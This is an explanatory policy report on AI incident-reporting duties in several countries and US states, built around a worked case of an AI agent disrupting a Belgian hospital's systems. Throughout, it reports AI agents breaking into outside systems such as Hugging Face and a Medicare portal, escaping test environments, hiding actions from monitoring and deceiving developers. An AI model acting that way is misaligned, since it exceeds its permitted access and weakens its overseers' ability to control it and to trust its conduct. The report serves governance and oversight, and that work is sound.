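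If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network and did enough damage, the company would have to report the incident because it operates the network. The procedures do not specify whether the agent's developer would have to report it too. But a developer whose agent maintains a bank's servers, for example, might have to tell the bank, because network operators' contracts with firms that provide cybersecurity or system maintenance must require those firms to notify the operator of incidents.

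An operator that fails to report faces penalties under China's other laws. Both the company and the staff responsible face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report leads to serious harm. An operator that took proper precautions, reported on time and limited the damage may get a reduced penalty or none. The law firm Mayer Brown's article *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) emphasises that the main duties come from earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so a company cannot work out its obligations from the new procedures alone.

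China also has a reporting duty written for AI, but it concerns content. Under Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who break the law with its service. The article sets no deadline in hours. The measures exclude research and development that is not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test.

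### Voluntary cooperation in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, does not require companies to report incidents. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI products to cooperate with government measures. Officials can therefore question a developer about an incident, and the developer is supposed to help, but the act sets no deadline and contains no penalties.

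The Japanese government wants to encourage AI development, and an approach without penalties may make companies more willing to talk. However, officials can only ask about incidents they already know about. They could have asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, which the company announced, but nobody outside OpenAI could have asked about the Medicare breach in August.

Japan's privacy law is stricter. A company must send the Personal Information Protection Commission a preliminary report on a serious leak within about three to five days. A full report is due within 30 days, or 60 if the leak may involve wrongdoing such as hacking. The rule would cover an AI incident that exposed personal data, but not one that exposed only statistics.

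Singapore's guidance for AI developers is voluntary too. Its 2024 *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* lists incident reporting among nine areas that developers should address. The binding duties are in general laws. Owners of critical information infrastructure must tell the Cyber Security Agency about certain attacks within two hours of becoming aware of them. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse can lead to a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Companies must report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator within three days, but that period starts only when the company has concluded that the breach is serious enough. New York's law has the same weakness, because its deadline also depends on when the company makes a determination.

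The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute gets access to models from the leading developers under voluntary agreements, often before release. Its staff test the models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and report what they find to the developer. The government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which is not legally binding, added a programme for sharing technical information about capabilities and security risks.

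This arrangement gives the institute detailed technical knowledge, but it is a weak substitute for incident reporting. Testing shows what a model can do under the testers' conditions, while the break-ins of 2026 were discovered mainly through developers' own logs. The institute also cannot fine a developer that does not report an incident.

British data protection law requires an organisation to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Failing to do so can bring a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

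In 2024 the British government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover essential services, data centres and some IT suppliers. An organisation whose systems were affected by a serious cyber incident would have to give a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital might therefore have to report it within a day, but the agent's developer would have no equivalent duty under the bill as introduced. The bill may have progressed since then, so its current status is worth checking.

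## How can a developer meet several thresholds and deadlines at once?

After an incident, a developer must work out which laws cover it and which deadline expires first. The simplest policy is to work to the earliest deadline and send every agency the same short notice. This is usually sensible for events that at least one law covers, but harder to justify for near misses, because there may be no agency ready to receive large numbers of those reports.

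### Thresholds: harm, possible harm and behaviour

Most AI laws set the reporting threshold at actual harm. In California, lawmakers limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

Fewer rules require developers to report possible harm. Under South Korea's draft safety notice, a newly discovered risk could require a report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers include near misses only in later reports on a serious incident, when they find a connected pattern.

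Under a few rules, a model's behaviour can be reportable even if it has harmed nobody. In California, New York and Illinois, this includes a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has to check an event against each law separately, because no single law is the strictest in every respect. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and a patient breaks a finger, the three state laws apply because they cover any bodily injury. The injury might not count under the EU's rules, which require serious harm to health. If the same model breaks into a hospital's network and injures nobody, the Code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches may apply, but the state laws probably do not.

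### The deadline rule

Deadlines differ in length and in what triggers them. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, reported that New York's legislators got the deadline cut from the 15 days in the governor's proposal to 72 hours. They also extended the requirement to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred, whereas the proposal, like California's law, covered only incidents that had definitely happened.

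The developer's first report is due at:

**min over j of (T_j + d_j)**

The developer's first report is due at the earliest value of T_j + d_j, where j is each set of reporting rules that applies, T_j is when the clock starts under those rules, and d_j is the time they allow. If one law has two possible triggers, as New York's does, the cautious choice is the earlier one.

A shorter reporting period can end after a longer one if it starts later. For example, a five-day period that starts on Monday ends on Saturday, a day before the end of a 72-hour period that starts that Thursday.

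Developers also need to check the law itself for when a deadline starts. The Assembly committee's summary of SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "the incident", but the enacted text, copied in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives them 15 days from discovering it. If a developer relying on the summary took 54 days to notice a breach, as OpenAI did with the one at Australia's Medicare portal, it would think it had missed the deadline before it knew about the breach.

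The rule gives only the latest permissible time, and some laws expect developers to report sooner. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", so a developer that already has the facts should not wait for the deadline. The list of applicable laws also changes. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as part of a push for a national framework built by the states, and each state that joins adds another deadline. But *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

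### A worked case: the Belgian hospital

Suppose a US developer discovers at 09:00 UTC on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent it is testing internally has disrupted a Belgian hospital's systems, injuring a patient. At 09:00 UTC on Wednesday 3 March, the developer concludes that the event qualifies for reporting. Its model is above the computing threshold in the state laws and is available in all three states. It has signed the Code of Practice, and the rules have not changed since December 2026.

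In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's periods start when the developer becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". That is Monday 1 March, when the developer learned of both the disruption and its agent's part in it. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the state's RAISE Act, has two triggers. The developer met one on Monday, when it had facts supporting a reasonable belief, and the other on Wednesday, when it made its determination. In California, "discovering" the incident most naturally means Monday as well.

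All the deadlines below fall at 09:00 UTC.

| Duty | Trigger | Time allowed | Deadline | If nobody is injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: imminent danger, if there is any | Discovery of the danger, here 1 March | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March | No duty |
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement, 1 March | 2 days | Wednesday 3 March | Same deadline |
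| New York and Illinois | Facts supporting a reasonable belief, 1 March | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March | No duty |
| New York, on the later trigger | Determination, 3 March | 72 hours | Saturday 6 March | No duty |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement, 1 March | 5 days | Saturday 6 March | Same deadline |
| EU Code: serious harm to health | Awareness of the model's involvement, 1 March | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | No duty |
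| California | Discovery, 1 March | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | No duty |

The times in the table assume a day is 24 hours. If a law counts whole calendar days instead, the developer has until the end of the last day, so these times are safe under either method.

If there is no imminent danger, the first deadline depends on how badly the agent damaged the hospital's systems. If the disruption is serious and irreversible, the EU report is due at 09:00 on Wednesday. That is also when the developer concludes that the event qualifies, so a company that waits for its lawyers to finish would have no time left to write the report. If engineers can restore the systems, the two-day limit probably does not apply, and the first reports are due to New York and Illinois on Thursday. The EU's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach ends on Saturday. A developer might not know on Monday whether the damage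 is permanent, so it should plan for Wednesday.

The report to California is due on 16 March. If "discovering" an event meant concluding that it qualifies, the deadline would be 18 March, but the developer gains little by relying on that reading.

#### If danger is imminent

The order changes if the developer also discovers on Monday morning that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, for example because the agent still controls the hospital's drug pumps. All three state laws then require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, by 09:00 on Tuesday, which is a day before the earliest EU deadline.

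The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. If it learns about the drug pumps at 15:00 on Tuesday, it has until 15:00 on Wednesday, six hours after the EU's two-day limit expires.

The statutes leave the developer to identify the appropriate authority. They mention police and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction", and a Californian police force can do little for patients in Belgium. The developer should call the hospital and the Belgian emergency services at once, and also notify a suitable US authority in case a state doubts that notifying a foreign one is enough. The ordinary report is "subject to" the 24-hour duty, which could mean that the urgent notice replaces it. But the two notices can go to different bodies, so sending both is safer.

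#### If nobody is injured

If no one is injured, the reporting duties in all three states don't apply unless the event fits another category, such as deception of the developer. The 24-hour duty doesn't apply either, even if patients are still in danger, because it covers only critical safety incidents. In the EU, the 15-day limit for harm to health doesn't apply, but the limits for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches do. The first report is therefore due on 3 March if the damage is irreversible and otherwise on 6 March.

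The remaining EU duty is also less certain, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers events during tests and whether a cybersecurity breach that causes none of the Act's four harms is a serious incident. A developer that has not signed the Code might conclude that it owes no report to anyone. If an AI agent disabled a hospital, several governments might therefore learn of it only if a patient was hurt.

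The hospital is likely to know about an injury before the developer does. Suppose the developer knows of no injury on 1 March, and the hospital reports one to it at 09:00 on 8 March. The deadline would then be 11 March in New York and Illinois, and 23 March in California. The Code's 15 days for harm to health would arguably still run from 1 March, when the developer learned of its model's involvement, so the developer would have only eight days left. The developer therefore needs to keep asking the hospital about patients after the first day.

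### A procedure for the company

A company has to do most of the work in advance because it can't design a procedure during an incident, especially one discovered at 01:00 in California (09:00 UTC in early March).

#### One internal threshold

A developer should set one internal threshold below the lowest legal one and base it on the AI's behaviour. For example, staff could have to alert an incident team whenever an agent acts on an outside system without permission, leaves its test environment, or hides its actions from monitoring. They would not need to know whether anyone was harmed. An alert would start an internal review, which might lead to a report to a government.

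Davis Wright Tremaine sensibly advises companies to ensure their procedures let staff distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. However, the facts needed to tell them apart may emerge late. For example, a practice page that fails to load looks like a bug until somebody notices that the agent used the real site instead. Staff should therefore send doubtful cases to the incident team and let that team decide the legal classification.

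The person who decides whether to report should not be in charge of releasing the model. The Code already requires a similar separation for risk management in general. At least one senior manager who supports and monitors it must not also run research or product development. Doing the same for reporting would make a product launch less likely to delay a notice.

#### One record of facts

The incident team should keep a single record, with times in UTC, from which it can read every trigger. It needs at least the following times:

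- when the event began and ended;
- when the first person or monitor noticed it;
- when the company learned that its model was involved;
- when it learned of any injury or other harm;
- when it had enough facts for a reasonable belief that the event qualified;
- when it decided that the event qualified;
- when it learned of any imminent danger.

The record should separate what the logs contain from what engineers infer, and list what is still unknown. Developers should protect logs from the start. According to the law firm act legal, the European Commission wants providers to track information continuously because it is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

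A developer can use the same record for most of the content of every report. The state laws also require the reasons why the event qualifies, and the developer has to write only those separately for each law.

#### Contacts by country

For each country where the company's agents could plausibly cause harm, the contact list should name the AI regulator, the cybersecurity agency, any AI safety institute and an emergency contact. The company should test the addresses regularly and note which offices answer at weekends, since two of the deadlines in the Belgian case fall on a Saturday. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread in a technical inbox for more than a day, and a telephone call would have avoided that delay.

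The developer should contact the affected organisation first when that organisation's systems may still be exposed. The organisation can close the weakness, and it may have its own legal duties that start when it learns of the breach.

#### A short preliminary notice

The first notice can be very short. In the Belgian case, it might read:

> This is a preliminary notice, sent at 15:00 UTC on 1 March 2027. During an internal test, an AI agent running on our model disrupted the systems of a hospital in Belgium. Our logs show that the agent first connected at 06:10 UTC today. The hospital has told us of one injured patient, and we are still investigating how the disruption contributed to the injury. We stopped the agent at 09:20 UTC and are preserving its logs. We do not know whether the hospital can fully restore its systems. We recommend that the authorities ask other hospitals using the same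 software to check whether the agent accessed their systems. We will send an update by 15:00 UTC on 3 March.

The developer would add the names of the hospital and the model, and one sentence for each state explaining why the event qualifies. The reports can be incomplete, because developers are to record missing information as missing under the Code, and California and New York accept amended reports.

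#### Updates to everyone together

Later updates should go to all the agencies together, with the same facts. Otherwise an official in Brussels may have a corrected account while one in New York still relies on the first. New York has a similar requirement for a developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's reporting rule. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that such a developer must send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time as it files them. The updates may need different annexes, since some agencies cannot protect technical secrets as well as others.

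A developer can follow the Code's timetable for every regulator, because the states set no dates for updates. If the developer sends the first report on 1 March, the next is due by 29 March. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

A developer that sends one notice to several agencies still has to meet each law's duties separately and use each agency's official channel. New York's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a complete report to the AI Office doesn't excuse a missing one in New York.

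### Should developers report to the strictest standard everywhere?

A developer could apply the strictest deadline everywhere or the strictest threshold everywhere. Applying the strictest deadline adds little burden. In the Belgian case, the developer has to report the event to California anyway, and would do so by 3 March instead of 16 March. The developer also avoids disputes about when it "discovered" or "determined" something. Most of the objections are to applying the strictest threshold, which would mean telling governments about events that their own laws do not cover.

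One objection to early notices is that they can raise false alarms. A notice may blame the wrong agent or overstate the damage, and a hospital might shut down working equipment as a result. Marking the notice as preliminary helps only if the recipient knows what to do with uncertain information. The notice should therefore state how confident the developer is and recommend a proportionate step, such as checking access logs before switching anything off.

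An agency that receives reports of every minor event from every developer may also become overloaded and miss the important ones. Singer and colleagues list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state's form also fits minor events poorly, because it has a box for explaining why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer reporting an event that does not qualify would have to say so there.

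Developers also worry about admitting too much too early. A first-day statement such as "our agent injured a patient" may turn out to be wrong if the hospital's backup power had failed independently. The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible. California and New York exempt reasonable statements made in good faith from their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These protections don't stop a court from reading the notice, so the developer should describe what the logs show and leave out conclusions about fault.

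The best policy is probably to use the strictest deadline for every agency that is owed a report, and a less formal channel for governments that have an interest in the incident but no legal right to a report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such a channel, in which a developer voluntarily briefs an agency on a new capability or on preliminary findings from its own tests. If nobody had been injured in Belgium, the developer could have given California's officials such a briefing. But an informal briefing is easy to postpone or forget, and the developer chooses what to disclose.

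### The case for covering near misses and internal events

GovAI, a research organisation, wants part of that choice to be set by law. Its September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

In 2026, even limited, voluntary investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons about how to build safer AI systems. Yet California did not require a report of that incident, and future incidents could reveal equally important failures without anyone having to report them or share the findings. If governments wait for injuries before requiring reports, people will be hurt before regulators learn about the weakness responsible.

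The second recommendation would matter more in the EU than in the United States. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before release, though the limits of that exemption are uncertain. The US state laws have no general exemption of this kind, and their reporting forms include questions about internal use. Under those laws, the obstacle to reporting is the harm threshold, so extending them to internal events would change little unless they also covered near misses.

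Developers can reasonably object to reporting internal events. Safety testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so a careful developer that tests a lot would have more to report than a careless one. A government that judged companies by the number of their reports would discourage testing. The state laws partly address this by not counting deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A wider rule could exclude any behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as its effects stayed inside the test. The Hugging Face break-in would still be reportable under such a rule, because the agents reached another company's systems.

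### How many near misses would there be?

In other fields, near misses are more common than harmful events, but estimates of the ratio vary widely. In the hospital study, 82% of safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1% caused a serious one. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses are 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

These figures differ widely, which may be partly because they count different things as harm. The hospital data had four to five harmless events for each harmful one, but more than 82 for each serious injury. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed a well-known ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for each major injury at work. That is only 10 harmless accidents per injury of any kind. Hospital staff may also fail to report many harmless events, which would make the hospital ratio too low.

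None of these ratios can be applied directly to AI agents, which can repeat the same mistake thousands of times in a day. As a rough guide to the scale, Anthropic's July review found that models got into outside systems in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a billion runs would include about 42,600 such cases, and OpenAI has reviewed billions of runs. The rate in ordinary work may be much lower, because Anthropic's figure comes from security tests in which models were trying to break into things. The figure also leaves out failed attempts, which would include many near misses.

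The objection that near misses would flood an agency is serious, because it could not read 42,600 separate reports. Grouping runs into incidents would greatly reduce the number. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents, and thousands of runs might share one cause. Other industries manage large numbers of mostly minor events through several channels. Wei and Heim report that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. They also cite an estimate that its systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But the aviation agency has had decades to build these systems, while the offices that receive AI reports are new to the task.

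### Would severity tiers solve the problem?

With severity tiers, developers would report the worst events immediately and minor ones later or in bulk. The following scheme shows how such tiers might work, though no AI law uses it.

| Tier | Events | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to a person, continuing danger, or an outside system that is still exposed | A call within hours and a written notice within 24 hours |
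| 2 | An agent enters an outside system without permission, or tries to, with no known harm | A written notice within 72 hours |
| 3 | An agent tries to leave a test and a barrier stops it | Totals, causes and notable examples every three months |

The Belgian incident would be in tier 1 even if nobody had been injured, as long as patients were in danger. The Hugging Face break-in would be in tier 1 or 2. Most near misses would be in tier 3, and the agency would receive them as a few pages of totals. Legislators could add these totals to the quarterly summaries on catastrophic risk that the state laws already require from large developers, without creating a new report.

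A related approach is to make reporting mandatory for serious events and voluntary for the rest. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a hybrid system that draws on the experience of other industries. Voluntary reporting of minor events would reduce the burden on developers, but an agency could not tell whether a company that reported none had none or chose not to report them.

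Under a tiered scheme, the developer still decides which tier an incident belongs in. OpenAI judged its agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to be below its threshold for disclosure, although the agent went on to break into the Medicare portal. If tiers depended only on harm, the failed attempt would have been in the lowest tier and might have appeared in a summary months later. The scheme above puts it in tier 2 because it also considers what the agent tried to do. A developer could still describe an attempted break-in as a harmless connection error.

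The severity of an event may also be unclear at first, so developers would need to move events up a tier as they learned more. The deadline for the higher tier should start when the developer learns the new facts. Otherwise, a developer that discovered an injury on the tenth day would already be late and would have a reason to leave the event in the lower tier.

An agency could limit misclassification by requesting the full logs for a random sample of tier 3 events. If a developer listed 2,000 of them in a quarter, the agency could reasonably check 50. The sample would probably show whether the developer regularly placed break-ins in tier 3, but it could easily miss a single one. It would also miss any events the developer had left out of the summary, and the agency would need access to the original logs to find those.

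## What may stay secret, and from whom?

The original logs an agency would need for such a check can contain trade secrets, patients' records and instructions for repeating an attack. The protections in the EU and the three US states' laws mostly apply after the developer has handed this material over. The laws do much less to let the developer control which other agencies or governments see it next.

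### Five kinds of sensitive information

A full report on the invented Belgian hospital incident could contain most of the kinds of information below.

| Information | Who may want to withhold it | Regulator | Another government | Affected party | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer | Needs enough to understand the cause | Same, if the model is sold there | Rarely needs them | Need the safety lesson, but could also copy the method | Needs only a plain account |
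| Details that help attackers | The developer, the affected party and the maker of the flawed software | Needs the severity first and the details later | Needs a warning if the same software is in use there | Needs everything at once | Need to know how the agent got past the safeguards | Needs them after the repair, if at all |
| Personal data | The people concerned and whoever holds their records | Needs numbers and types, seldom names | Same, if its residents are affected | Needs to know whom to warn | No need | No need |
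| Legally privileged material | The developer and its lawyers | Wants to know what the company knew, and when | Same | Wants it if it sues | Little need | Wants to know if the company hid something |
| Classified information | The government that classified it | Needs the safety facts but may lack clearance | Depends on its relations with the first government | Needs a warning | Need to know about a shared fault | Has an interest in how its government uses AI |

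A developer has good reason to keep trade secrets from its rivals, but only a weak reason to keep them from a regulator, because details of the training or testing often explain the failure. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have understood the false police tip without knowing what instructions the model had received. However, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the failure or for a court.

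Personal data is usually easy to leave out. The AI Office needs to know that one patient suffered a serious injury, but not the patient's name. But if the agent copied patient records into the developer's logs, the hospital needs to know exactly which ones so that it can warn the patients.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold its lawyers' confidential advice. It protects the advice but not the underlying facts, so an engineer's log doesn't become privileged when somebody emails it to a lawyer. Most US federal appeals courts have ruled that a company that shows privileged material to a government agency can no longer withhold it from people who sue. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in competition cases, and the AI Office might take the same view. The developer should therefore keep its lawyers' analysis out of its incident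 reports.

A developer usually cannot decide on its own whether to release classified information. It can ask the government concerned to approve an unclassified version of the report that describes how the model failed but omits the model's task.

### What Article 78 protects

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, security interests, investigations and classified information. Article 55 extends this protection to reports about general-purpose models. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. *Recital 167* gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

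Article 78 governs how officials treat information, but it doesn't entitle a developer to withhold any. Its protection of trade secrets has exceptions taken from an earlier EU directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

Article 78 leaves authorities largely free to exchange information with each other and issue warnings, including across borders. It also does not override duties to give evidence under criminal law. The Commission and EU countries may send confidential information to regulators outside the EU without the developer's permission, if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

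Once Article 73 applies, a national authority that learns of an infringement of fundamental rights must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. If a recruitment company reported a biased screening program to a market regulator, the regulator would therefore have to inform an equality body.

Companies might also abuse the protection by labelling too much as secret. According to a commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), trade secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce. If half the pages of a report are marked confidential, the official who receives it may spend weeks arguing about the markings.

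### The rules in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York let developers redact the documents they publish, such as safety frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows a redaction only if it is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the same rule.

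The redaction rule does not cover incident reports, which the developer sends to the state and does not publish. This matters little for the first report, since a "short and plain statement" of the event needs no trade secrets. The table lists the separate rules on what the state can do with a report after receiving it, taken from SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the act of the Illinois General Assembly.

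| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else may receive a report | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Risks to trade secrets and security | The sender must "strongly consider" them | The sender may consider them | The sender must "strongly consider" them |
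| Requests under public records law | Exempt | Exempt, even after another agency receives the report | Exempt |
| Yearly anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

New York's office has the most freedom to pass on reports. It may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include another state and perhaps a foreign government, whereas California and Illinois do not mention foreign governments. New York's office may also ignore trade secrets entirely when deciding whether to share a report.

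The exemptions from public records laws also have gaps. California exempts reports from its Public Records Act, but that act does not govern the Legislature or federal agencies, so they would apply their own disclosure rules. New York's exemption still applies when a report is shared with other agencies, but a state cannot bind the federal government or a foreign one. None of the exemptions stops a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

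The exemptions may not cover voluntary reports either. California's protects a report "of a critical safety incident", but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state had concluded the Hugging Face break-in was not one. If OpenAI had sent California a detailed account anyway, it could not have been sure that the state could refuse a journalist's request for it. A developer has the least assurance of confidentiality for the near misses and lesser break-ins that it isn't obliged to report.

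### Onward sharing

A developer may trust an agency but not everyone the agency can share a report with. Suppose the developer tells Australia's AI Safety Institute how an agent broke into a widely used program. The institute might pass the method to an intelligence service, and some intelligence services use such flaws to spy. Or suppose the developer briefs an emergency office in California, which sends the report to an agency that is preparing to sue. In either case, the developer might write its next report more cautiously.

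Intelligence services deal with a similar problem through originator consent, which means a recipient must ask the service that supplied the information before passing it on. Security teams that handle software flaws use a simpler version, the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender labels a message with a colour. Red means that only the individual recipients may see it, amber allows sharing within their organisation and with clients who need to know, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit. Recipients must ask the sender before sharing more widely than the label allows. The labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own.

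The AI laws contain no equivalent for developers. The nearest provision is in Article 78, which requires authorities to consult the national authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it. This applies only to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only if disclosure would endanger public and national security. The supplying authority can object to the disclosure but can't veto it, and the developer has no role.

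Requiring the originator's consent delays warnings. If a warning passes through three agencies and each waits eight hours for permission, the last recipient gets it a day later than it could have. The wait would be longer at a weekend, or if the request went to an inbox like the one at Services Australia. In the meantime, a hospital running the same software as the Belgian one might be attacked.

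Agencies can reduce the delay by having the sender approve a list of recipients when it files the report, or by agreeing in advance that recipients may share anything needed to prevent death or injury. Reports can also include a less sensitive version that recipients may pass on freely. Intelligence services do this in some reports with a "tearline", putting the full account above the line and the less sensitive version below it. A developer could do the same by putting the harm, the affected software and the recommended action on the first page, and the exploit and training details in an annex.

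In intelligence, the originator is the service that collected the information, but an AI incident report usually comes from the company whose product failed. If that company could veto onward sharing, it could keep its failures from every government except the first one it told. It would be better to give the agency that receives the report the right to consent to onward sharing, and give the developer a right to be heard before the annex is shared further.

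### When a security agency asks for silence

Suppose that on Monday 1 March, the day the developer discovers the Belgian incident, a US security agency asks it to tell nobody for ten days. The agency wants to see whether a foreign group is using the same software flaw. Staying silent until 11 March would take the developer past the deadlines in New York and Illinois (4 March) and the EU's limit for a cybersecurity breach (6 March), but not past California's limit (16 March).

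The state laws have no clause that lets a developer report late at an agency's request. The EU's Code of Practice allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances". These might include a foreign agency's request, but the developer would have to persuade the AI Office that the request justified the delay.

A request for secrecy also has less legal force than an order, so a developer that agrees to a request has chosen to miss its reporting deadlines. But if a court order or the rules on classified information forbid disclosure, the developer could commit a crime in one country by filing a report that it is an offence to withhold in another. Its lawyers would then have to ask the agency or a court, before the first deadline, for permission to report.

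In most cases the developer can avoid the conflict by asking the agency to specify in writing which facts are sensitive. The agency probably wants to keep the flaw and the foreign group secret, and cares much less about hiding the fact that an AI agent injured a patient. The developer can report the injury on time, leave out the sensitive facts and, if the agency allows it, say that it has omitted something at a government's request. It should not list those facts as unknown, because that would mislead the recipient. It should also ask the agency to contact the AI Office directly. If patients are still in danger, no request should delay a warning to the hospital.

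### When investors must hear first

Publicly traded companies have a separate duty to inform investors. Under a 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The rule covers incidents on the company's own systems, so it applies mainly to the victim. If a listed developer's agent breaks into someone else's network, the developer normally has no duty under this rule, although it must not mislead investors. The rule might apply if the agent misbehaved on the developer's own research computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

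If the Belgian hospital belongs to a US company listed in New York, and the company decides on Wednesday 3 March that the incident is material, it must tell investors by Tuesday 9 March. By then, the AI Office will have little more than a first notice. The company can postpone disclosure only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and the postponements can total up to 120 days. An unfinished investigation or a regulator's wish for secrecy is not a ground for delay.

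The announcement can be brief, because the SEC doesn't require technical details that would hinder the response to the incident. But if the developer planned to use all of California's 15 days, officials there would read about the incident in the news a week before the report was due. The developer should ask the victim early whether it is a listed company, and send every regulator a notice before the announcement.

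EU law gives listed companies more discretion. They must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, but they can decide by themselves to delay if they meet certain conditions, including that publication would harm their legitimate interests and that they can keep the information confidential.

### When a flaw has no repair yet

Anyone who reads a full description of a software flaw before the developer has fixed it can exploit it. But the affected party needs the description immediately, because it may have to disconnect the program.

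The developer can resolve most of this conflict by sending different people different details. It should send the full method over an encrypted channel to a named person at the affected organisation and to the software's maker. It can tell regulators that an unrepaired flaw exists, how serious it is and who already knows. It can wait until the flaw is repaired to publish an account, because none of the AI laws requires it to publish an incident report. Security researchers have long worked this way, and they set a time limit so that the maker does not stall. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days.

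The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, applies a similar principle to the makers of software and connected devices. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in their product. In exceptional cases, the authority that receives the warning can delay passing it to other countries. It is unclear whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack counts as a "malicious actor".

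| Rule | Can secrecy delay the first notice? |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No provision for it |
| EU Code of Practice | Only in undefined "exceptional circumstances" |
| AI Act, Article 73, once it applies | No, but the first report can be incomplete |
| SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents | Yes, if the US Attorney General agrees |
| EU rules for listed companies | Yes, by the company's own decision, on conditions |
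| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No, but the authority can delay onward sharing |

### Two proposals for confidential reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which governments, developers and independent experts receive different parts of the same information. Only governments would learn about a model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. All three groups would receive accounts of incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute information to get any. Rivals would see potentially damaging reports without the company's name, while governments with good security would see the name.

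This would remove some real reasons for silence. A company could admit a mistake without giving its methods to competitors, and would know that those competitors were taking the same risk. The paper also sensibly proposes that the government bodies receiving reports should be independent and able to protect, understand and act on the information. Several of the researchers, including Kolt, did the work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in confidentiality, but the proposal would give governments more information than most current laws do.

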